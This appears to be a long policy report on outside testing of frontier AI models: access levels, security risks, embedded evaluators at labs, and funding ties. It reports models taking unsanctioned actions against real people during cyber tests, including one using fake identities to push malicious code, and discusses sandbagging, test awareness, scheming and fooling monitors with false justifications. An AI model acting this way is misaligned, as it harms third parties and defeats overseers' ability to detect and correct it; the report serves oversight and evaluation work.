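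A government institute is therefore a better check on a lab than on its own government. Having two institutes helps, because Britain's might report a danger that the US government would rather keep quiet, and vice versa. Mythos 5.1 did not get that second check. METR had assessed the model, but METR does not assess biological weapons risks. Britain's institute would have been a particularly useful second tester because the model was built for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

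A British law might not have helped, because the obvious rule would require a test before a lab could sell a model in Britain, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States.

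## How much access testers get and the risks it creates

Testers who get a model before its release may be able to do little more with it than paying customers can. A tester who can only send prompts can find out less than one who can also retrain the model and look inside it.

With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the replies. A lab can make this much more useful without revealing how the model works inside by supplying a helpful-only version, switching off the filters, and showing the model's written reasoning, known as the chain of thought. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts all of this as black-box access. The reasoning can show whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it refused. But testers can't try every possible prompt, so the result depends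 heavily on which ones they think of.

Grey-box access lets testers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. It also lets them see the probability the model gave to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), which saves a lot of work. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who can only read replies needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). With grey-box access, the tester can calculate the answer's probability in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, though only for the exact wording they check.

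White-box access covers the whole model. Testers can read and change its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a prompt. They can also use gradients, which show how the output would shift if an input or part of the model changed slightly. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) explains that unusual gradient patterns can expose a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The paper compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

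### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice calls for labs to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026 to fill this gap. Each level combines a kind of model access with a certain amount of information about the model, because testers who know how the lab trained and protected it can choose better tests and interpret the results better.

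| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, checkpoints, helpful-only version, reasoning, filters on or off | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities, filter responses | Also activations, gradients, direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, risky topics in the training data, how well safeguards perform, the lab's assurances about its own tests | Also a detailed account of how the lab ran its tests | Also full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds |
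| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| When it fits | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk | A big jump in ability | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

A lab can give different levels of each kind of access, such as deep access to the model but little information about its training. More of one only sometimes makes up for less of another. Token probabilities can partly compensate for a short testing period, because the tester needs fewer samples. But a backdoor is very hard to find without access to the model's internals, even for a tester who has the full training data.

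Most of the outside assessments with published dates gave testers too little time to meet AL1. Labs have done better on the other measures. OpenAI has in the past offered fine-tuning and token probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters and details of the design. Charnock and colleagues therefore think AL2 is "clearly within reach". AL3 was still experimental when they wrote, because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

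The advice on when each level of access fits relies on the lab's own assessment of the model, a weakness it shares with the Frontier Model Forum's advice on how much outside testing a model needs.

The labels could cause confusion too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but moves the raw chain of thought and the system prompt up to AL2. A lab that says it gave "AL1 access" should therefore list what it provided.

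### The same question at each level

Suppose a new model solves only 15% of a set of hard hacking problems, which puts it safely below the lab's threshold. The lab asks an outside tester whether the model is really that weak or is sandbagging. (The figures in this example are invented.)

At AL1, the tester runs the helpful-only version with the filters off and reads its reasoning. If the model writes that it should fail to avoid being restricted, the tester has strong evidence of sandbagging. If the reasoning shows no such intent, the tester can report only that a reasonable search found nothing, because the model may be weak or may be sandbagging without writing that down.

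At AL2, the tester can fine-tune a copy of the model on a few dozen worked solutions and then set it new problems. If the score jumps to 60%, the model probably had most of the ability already, because so few examples are unlikely to teach it. The tester can check this by giving an older, weaker model the same training. The lab then knows that the original score of 15% was far too low, but the tester still can't tell whether the model was underperforming on purpose or just needed better instructions. If the score hardly moves, the tester can be more confident that the weakness is real.

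At AL3, the tester can look for the cause of a low score. They might tell the model to fail some easy problems on purpose, record its activations, and train a small program, called a probe, to recognise the pattern. If the same pattern appears when the model fails the hacking problems, and the score rises when the tester suppresses it, the model was probably sandbagging. The tester can also read the lab's own transcripts to see whether its staff ever got a higher score. But a probe that finds nothing doesn't rule out sandbagging, because failing on request may look different inside the network from failing without being told to.

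### The argument over white-box access

In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* argued for giving outsiders white-box access. Apollo's main worry is evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Apollo's evidence comes partly from a project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the o3 model's written reasoning. When they removed its remarks about being tested, its rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with ordinary black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning, so they couldn't have run this experiment.

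Even testers who can read a model's reasoning may not be able to tell when it recognises a test. Anthropic's staff examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that it recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, but it mentioned this in its written reasoning in only 0.8%. If the internal measure is accurate, a tester who relied on the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

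Apollo Research wants evaluators to have, at a minimum, access to a model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. Some labs can steer a model by changing its activations so that it treats a test as real, and Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. In general, it wants outside evaluators to get whatever access the lab's own testers used, unless the lab can show that they don't need it.

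Apollo tests models for the labs, so it would benefit from such a rule. But the demand for parity is hard to dismiss as self-interest, because a lab that steers its own model during safety tests has already built the tool and decided that it improves the tests.

Labs are reluctant to give testers access mainly because they fear for their trade secrets, according to Hurel and colleagues. The labs worry that an outsider could copy a model, work out how it was built, or tamper with it. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 with evaluators, security specialists and lab staff. Google supported the project.

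Labs have some reason to fear giving outsiders deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a commercial model's architecture from its token probabilities, and access to activations and gradients would make this easier. They also note that an evaluator who works for several labs may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues also list the risk that worrying behaviour could become public and hurt the lab's reputation, though people outside the lab have little reason to accept this as grounds for refusing access.

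However, Apollo isn't asking for a copy of the model. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any analysis on the model while its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, stay on the lab's servers. A tester could still learn something about the design this way, but the risk is much smaller than that of sending the weights to another organisation. A lab with good reason to refuse to send out its weights therefore has much less reason to refuse a few vetted testers who want to study activations on its own machines.

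### Theft, leaks and tampering

Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside access into seven categories. Someone might steal the model, rebuild it from what they learn about its training, tamper with it, or get past its safeguards. Someone might also expose secrets by accident, steal a tester's credentials, or keep using access that should have ended. Any of these could help someone use the model to do harm.

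The RUSI report rates how much each type of access adds to each risk. The table shows four of the risks, with a dash where the authors thought the risk did not apply.

| What the tester can reach | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it | Tampering | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Medium | Low | – | Medium |
| Internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Internals, to change | Medium | – | High | Medium |
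| Training data | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, which the authors call indicative. They also say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their real examples don't necessarily come from outside evaluations. The closest example to one is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not get it back.

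The two groups seem to disagree about how risky fine-tuning is. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they think poses little security risk. Hurel and colleagues treat it as a way of changing the model's internals, the riskiest type of access on their list. The risk depends largely on how the lab sets it up. A tester who trains a separate copy on the lab's servers can't affect the version customers use, provided the lab keeps the two apart. But the copy may be more dangerous than the original, so the lab also has to guard it and delete it afterwards.

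Most of the remedies in the RUSI report are standard practice in computer security. A lab can guard against theft by keeping the weights in a computing environment that lets nothing out, logging what testers do, and having them agree to destroy their data. It can guard against stolen credentials by requiring hardware keys, checking an evaluator's security before granting access, and requiring evaluators to report any breach. Accounts should expire automatically when the test ends. The lab can prevent tampering by giving testers only the access they need. The report assigns the technical measures to the lab and nearly all the rest to the lab and the evaluator jointly.

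Some of these measures create a risk for the tester. A lab that reviews every prompt to spot theft will also see the tester's private test questions, and could train its next model on them. The tester needs a promise that the lab's security staff will keep the questions from the people who train the models.

Hurel and colleagues focused on what people might do, maliciously or by mistake, and mostly set aside misbehaviour by the model itself. Two months after they published, models that outsiders were testing attacked real targets.

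### Tests that reached real targets

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise for AI agents on a simulated network. The institute ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

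No agent had escaped from its test environment. The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the labs' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. This was common practice, but the institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents what they could and couldn't do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

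Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That figure is not a reliable estimate of how often it would misbehave again, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

On 4 August, OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) disclosed its models' part in this and a separate incident at Irregular. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In one exercise, the fictional target's name happened to match a real web address. The model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and used credentials it found there. Irregular paused the tests. Its audit was still under way but had found no effects beyond the site's own data. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*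 (2026), Anthropic's three July incidents also began with a misconfigured outside test environment.

These cases call for different remedies. Irregular needed to isolate its test environment as fully as it believed it already had. The British institute had to change its plan, because the connection had worked as intended.

In October the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, but it still treated the model's conduct as a separate failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined all nine Mythos 5 runs and agreed that the model's unsanctioned actions had affected real people and organisations.

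Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. Training could have improved, or the models could have realised they were being tested. White-box access could help settle this by letting a tester suppress the newer models' internal signs of recognising a test, rerun the exercise in a simulation, and see whether the attacks returned.

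### What the new precautions cost

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, said the institute could now resume most of its testing. The institute had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designed them. Staff must now justify each internet connection instead of providing one by default. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute had also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

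These precautions limit what the model can reach without reducing what the tester can learn about its internals. A tester can fine-tune a model, read its reasoning and study its activations on a computer with no internet connection. Better containment makes deep access safer to give, because a helpful-only model with its filters off can do less damage in a sealed environment.

However, a sealed environment can make a cyber test less realistic. Real attackers look things up and download tools, and a model that can't do this may seem less capable than it is. The institute hopes to avoid this problem with fine-grained controls, which could let an agent fetch a tool but not contact a stranger. Testers can also simulate the outside world. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations put no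 real maintainers at risk, but AISI can't be sure the model would do the same outside them.

In the study of Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues warned that models could be harder to monitor if they give invalid justifications for their actions. A monitor may allow an action because the agent wrote that "these people are part of the exercise", so it also has to check what the agent is doing and where its messages are going.

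The pause reduced outside testing for about two months. The British institute tested Astra in early September, before it resumed its riskiest cyber work, so it presumably had to leave out some of its most demanding tests. Such a delay would have disrupted testing less if testers had been given longer access before release.

The labs' response would be a larger threat to access. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what isolation and monitoring it expects from them. Careful evaluators will lose little if the review produces a list of security requirements. But if OpenAI stops giving outsiders models with the filters off, evaluators will lose access that even AL1 includes, and will find it much harder to tell whether a model is weak or just well guarded.

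Anthropic responded to its own incidents by giving an outside organization, METR, more access. The two signed an agreement for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it.

Small evaluators may struggle to pay for sealed networks and constant monitoring, so a lab that demands both could end up working only with large ones. Labs could avoid this by providing the secure environment themselves, including at their own offices. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site testing the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By the following autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were trying it.

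## Evaluators working inside the labs

Evaluators who test a model from outside the lab can study only what the lab sends them. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within the lab, usually in its offices, where they can use internal systems, question staff and read documents. GovAI recommends giving them about as much access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. It prefers in-person visits because the lab can guard its secrets better and the evaluators learn more from the people around them, though in theory they could work remotely, as some employees do.

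### What a test of the finished model misses

Before labs sell their newest models, they use them internally to write code, run experiments, and help train, test and monitor other models. These internal agents may work with fewer safeguards than the public versions, and some may be able to access a lab's model weights or start training runs. An agent with the wrong aims could do serious damage inside the lab even if no customer ever used it. Some models are never sold, so there is no upcoming release to serve as an occasion for having them tested.

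How much damage an agent could do depends partly on how the company running it controls and monitors it. If an agent copies a file unrelated to its task, the outcome depends on whether its permissions allow the copy, whether a monitor covers that kind of work, and whether somebody reads the alert that night or the following week. An outside tester could not learn any of this by sending the same model thousands of prompts. Apollo Research made this one of its main arguments for embedded evaluators in September 2026, along with the danger from internal use and the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested.

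Evaluators also learn little about how a model developed by testing only the finished version. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%, according to research that GovAI cites. Evaluators with saved checkpoints can see such a rise and examine the training data used between two checkpoints, while those with only the final version get a single figure. A model might even begin to scheme halfway through training and then learn to word its reasoning innocently, in which case the final version would show no obvious signs of scheming.

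A lab could try to avoid this by building a copy of its internal set-up for outsiders to test remotely. GovAI doubts that this would work well, because labs keep changing their models, tools and permissions, and an outsider would struggle to verify that the copy still matched the original. METR's experience at Anthropic supports this doubt. METR found one weakness there that it said would be "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

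### What a lab gains and what it risks

GovAI lists five benefits of working on site, including access to these internal risks and better security. A remote tester with deep access needs credentials that work over the internet, and an attacker who breaks into the tester's network can use them too. The lab can instead give an on-site evaluator a company laptop and a locked room.

Embedded evaluators can also investigate more deeply, by asking the engineer who built the system about a surprising result or comparing documents with staff accounts. They may find weaknesses before these cause an incident, and then test the repair on the real system. Anthropic fixed one flaw less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

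Finally, a resident team could respond faster after something goes wrong, because it already has its contracts signed and knows the systems. This is plausible, but nobody has tried it yet. METR went into OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that the incident "temporarily slowed model development" and caused great cost and delay, so evaluators who caught even one such failure early could save a lab a lot of money.

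The first difficulty is that evaluators inside a lab may learn trade secrets. They may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, and an employee may tell a friendly evaluator more over lunch than in a formal interview. GovAI suggests separate rooms, activity logs, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can join a rival. With a strict enough waiting period, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join one immediately.

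Labs may also fear what the evaluators will find, because lawyers could later demand the evaluators' records. In a similar case, an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. GovAI suggests some procedures to reduce this risk but thinks labs will mostly have to accept it. That seems right, because people would have no reason to be reassured by an assessment that could never embarrass the lab.

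The remaining difficulty is the work involved. The lab has to vet the evaluators, equip them and find staff to answer their questions, though it does much of this for any new employee. The burden is heavier for the evaluators because there are so few of them. A permanent team of six at each of four labs would require 24 experienced people, some of whom would otherwise be testing models before release.

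### Examiners in banks and nuclear plants

Other industries have long had outside inspectors on their premises. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank supervisor, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems.

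These examiners work for public authorities with legal powers, so a bank can't send them away, whereas an AI lab can usually dismiss its evaluators. In this respect the labs are closer to countries that accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that nuclear material isn't going into weapons. A country must consent to each inspector by name, partly to protect industrial secrets. The inspectors keep to agreed "strategic points", and the country's representatives may accompany them. OpenAI has negotiated rather similar terms with its evaluators.

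The case for a permanent presence may be stronger in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor works much the same way from month to month, while a lab may change its models, monitors and permissions several times between visits. But an AI evaluator often has to work out what good practice would be, whereas a nuclear inspector can check a plant against detailed rules.

### What to examine, and for how long

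GovAI would start with three subjects. The first is monitoring of internal agents. Evaluators would check whether it covers the activity that matters, recognises harmful behaviour, and alerts a suitable reviewer in time. The second is the controls that should hold if monitoring fails, such as sealed environments and limits on the data, computing power and passwords an agent can obtain. The third is alignment. Evaluators would test checkpoints during training and ask whether today's methods will still work on stronger models. GovAI suggests asking the lab's researchers to predict this three, six and twelve months ahead, and to say whether replacements will be ready for any methods they expect to fail.

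METR's early work covered much of monitoring, but not how staff handle the alerts. GovAI knew of no trial of security controls. Labs may be especially reluctant to let outsiders examine these controls, because a description of how a lab contains its agents would also help an attacker break in or an agent escape.

Evaluators have three ways to gather evidence, and each has a weakness that the others can partly make up for:

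- Using the systems directly shows how safeguards work in practice, but a test on live equipment can set off false alarms or disrupt real work.
- Talking to staff brings out knowledge that nobody has written down. Employees may censor themselves, however, or move awkward discussions to places the evaluators can't see.
- Reading documents lets evaluators check the lab's claims against its own records, though the lab's lawyers may need to go through the files beforehand.

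Suppose a lab's policy requires staff to review serious alerts within an hour. The log might show that they usually do, but an engineer might mention that nobody is on duty on Sundays. An evaluator who had seen only the policy would miss that gap and report that the lab had a good system.

A fixed-length visit is easy to plan, but it can end just as the evaluators find something interesting. An open-ended review lets them follow the evidence, but it can drag on unless both sides agree in advance what counts as finished. A continuous presence avoids both problems but costs the most. It might also make the evaluators too friendly with the people they assess, so GovAI proposes that colleagues who don't work at the lab periodically review their findings.

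If evaluators come only for limited visits and the lab chooses the dates, it may invite them only when it expects good results. A regular schedule prevents that but gives staff time to make things look better before each visit. An agreed event, such as a serious incident or a big jump in a model's abilities, can also trigger a visit, but the evaluators then rely on the lab to tell them it has happened. Surprise visits, which are common in food hygiene inspections, would show how a lab works on a normal day, but they are hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting and a company laptop.

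GovAI concludes that AI is advancing fast enough to justify continuous assessment now, with regular and triggered visits as a stopgap. The argument is persuasive for monitoring, where findings go out of date quickly. But there are so few evaluators that a lab that insisted on permanent teams for every subject might have to wait longer to get any team.

### The first visits

METR had one employee on site at Anthropic for three weeks for an exercise in March 2026. This was a one-off arrangement, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up.

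Three outside researchers visited OpenAI that summer to investigate what its agents had done, and how they had reasoned and cooperated, during the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to Redwood Research, the team looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July and did not cover earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

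The evaluators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions and address gaps in earlier drafts. They asked how OpenAI had put together the data they were reading and requested a fuller set of transcripts. Such requests are easier to make in person, and the extra days support GovAI's case for flexible deadlines.

However, the team had far more evidence than three people could read. There were roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries on a message board that the agents had used. At ten seconds each, the entries alone would take one person more than 3,300 hours. The evaluators passed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 worth of computing. The transcripts were also missing an estimated tenth of the activity they were meant to record. The evaluators couldn't question the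 model involved either, so even though they worked inside the lab, their account is a careful reconstruction from incomplete records.

On 22 October METR reported on a third exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Across these visits, the evaluators found weaknesses in how both companies oversaw their own AI systems.

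### OpenAI's November pilots

OpenAI announced four further assessments on 16 November. It had prepared the ground in September with a list of four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The November programme gives each organisation a different job and different access:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use |
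|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | In the first stage: selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect bad behaviour | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning; selected internal tests; past transcripts; safety case documents |
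| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire | How training runs are going, and how to debug them | The internals of models |

Apollo Research has the largest team of those whose terms have been published. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that comes to about 500 days of work, compared with about 15 for METR's visit to Anthropic and at most 18 for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

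Apollo's subject is subversion, meaning an attempt by a model to undermine the methods that keep it, or the models that come after it, aligned and under control. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it argues that a developer can safely continue only if it can confidently make four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming find no tendency towards it.
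3. The model never attempted it while the lab was using the model internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the lab would detect it.

The pilot takes one question from each claim. The fourth claim supports the other three, because a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the lab could not have noticed an attempt. It may also be the hardest to establish, because evaluators can show that a monitor catches the examples they give it, but a model might hide its reasoning in a way nobody has thought to try.

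*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, whose team will spend six weeks on site from early December. The team will review the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The models include at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and Transluce can run some of its own tests on them. Outsiders have rarely been able to review a lab's own tests. If a test is weak, a bad model can pass it every time, and readers of the system card would see only that the model passed.

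METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed during one run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as promising that METR can set its own priorities and choose its own experiments within that run and the agreed limits on access. OpenAI chose the run, but it is a sensible choice because it is the company's biggest. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the company's monitoring.

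Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor and repair its training runs. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, and he relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn less from it about whether OpenAI's claims are true.

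### Employee-level access, promised and given

Under their published terms, none of the November pilots gives evaluators the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

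Critics told NPR that the programme was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx also objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Mowshowitz said that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, and he saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

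The rule about conversations is probably the most damaging of these limits. Evaluators would want to meet employees who have worries that management doesn't share, but those employees are unlikely to speak up if the company has to know about it first. The lack of Slack access is easier to defend. GovAI wants evaluators to have access to internal messages, but admits that such channels mix safety matters with personal information and unrelated business plans. A lab could give evaluators access to only the channels its safety and monitoring teams use.

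Explaining OpenAI's approach, spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. OpenAI added that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

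These replies describe a different principle from the one in the pledge. OpenAI gives each evaluator the access it thinks the agreed task needs. Under GovAI's proposal, evaluators would start with the access of a comparable employee and get any further information they requested unless the lab had a specific reason to refuse. Even employees can't open every file, and limiting people to what they need is ordinary security practice. But an evaluator often doesn't know what to ask for until something odd turns up, so it matters a great deal whether the evaluator has to justify a request or the lab has to justify a refusal.

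Before it signed, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the lab's decisions. By early December, Apollo was complaining about access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to answer its main questions. Researchers at Nightingale also doubted that it could reach a definitive finding.

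Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The published plan had two stages, and OpenAI had listed the access for the first, so the disagreement may be partly about which limits are temporary. But that list included monitoring systems and flagged behaviour as well as training records, considerably more than Meinke described.

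If Meinke is right, the pilot could still find problems but could offer very little reassurance. A single training task that rewarded subversion would disprove Apollo's first claim. Finding nothing in one part of one model's training would leave the other parts unchecked, and it would show nothing about how models behaved while OpenAI's staff were using them. The pilot's six people can't fill those gaps in four months without access to the records.

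The public knows about the dispute because OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has said it will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. These terms make it harder for the lab to present a narrow assessment as a broad one, though they don't give an evaluator more access.

### Anthropic and the other labs

Dario Amodei had promised to give evaluators at Anthropic permissions similar to those of the internal staff who assess risk. The company chose Accenture to send the first evaluators, and a pilot followed in October.

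METR has had some of its best access at Anthropic, over several jobs: the three weeks in March, the reviews of risk reports in October and November, and the investigation of the summer's incidents. Anthropic let its employees share confidential information with the investigators. But METR had to agree on each job separately, whereas the team Amodei proposed would already be there when something changed.

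All publicly known embedded assessments have taken place at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Meta have opened up less, but in early 2026 both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the company-wide exercise behind METR's risk report. Each company let METR read its internal models' raw reasoning and answered a long questionnaire on topics such as how staff used and monitored AI. METR could therefore learn about practices that no test of a released model would show, but it had to rely heavily on what the companies told it.

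Elon Musk and Satya Nadella have expressed general support, but this has not yet placed any evaluators inside xAI or Microsoft. GovAI warns that, as with mutual testing, a lab that volunteers takes on legal and reputational risks that its more secretive rivals avoid.

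## Who pays the testers and who controls what they publish

Evaluators who work inside a lab can learn more than those who test its models remotely, but they also depend more on the lab. The lab supplies their laptops, desks and the computing power for their experiments. It decides whether they can come back and usually reads their report before the public does. An honest evaluator can work under these terms, but readers need to know the terms to judge how much to trust a reassuring report.

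### Money, computing and the next invitation

Payment is the most obvious tie between a lab and its outside testers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or with credits for using its models, and says payment never depends on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator who needs another contract still has a reason to write one.

METR takes no payment from labs for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, accepts nothing from others, and discloses in every public report whether it received funding. Anthropic chose Accenture to provide its first evaluators after the September pledge. Accenture has much closer commercial ties to Anthropic than any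 of these nonprofits has to the labs it assesses.

Free computing from a lab is less of a temptation than cash because evaluators can't keep it for themselves, but it gives the lab some control over how thoroughly they test. If a model misbehaves on average once in every 1,000 runs, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing it happen in 3,000 runs but only a 26% chance in 300. Few nonprofits could buy as much computing for every job as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack used.

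An evaluator that refuses a lab's money still needs access to the lab. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators inside so far, so an evaluator that fell out with either would lose access to one of the only two labs that allow it. An evaluator that feared this could choose a less awkward question or soften a verdict without writing anything false. METR's blunt reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are some evidence that METR hasn't done this, though outsiders can't see which questions an evaluator decided not to ask.

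People also move between labs and evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, who led the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* on checking models by reading their reasoning, both later joined OpenAI. Few people have these skills, so some movement is inevitable, and it helps each side understand the other. But an evaluator who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason not to annoy its managers. OpenAI's rules for the November pilots include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods". GovAI's suggested waiting period applied to jobs at rival labs. A similar wait before evaluators join the lab they assessed would make a job there less tempting.

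Some evaluators also offer products, such as Apollo Research's monitoring tool, Watcher, and Transluce's Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents do. If labs became important customers for such tools, the evaluators would have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them, even if the assessments were free.

Donors to testing groups can also have financial ties to the labs. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He and Cari Tuna also fund Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has supported Apollo Research. Such an indirect tie is unlikely to affect a particular test. It may have more influence on which evaluators grow and which dangers they study, because evaluators in a small field with a few big donors will tend to share those donors' concerns.

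### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

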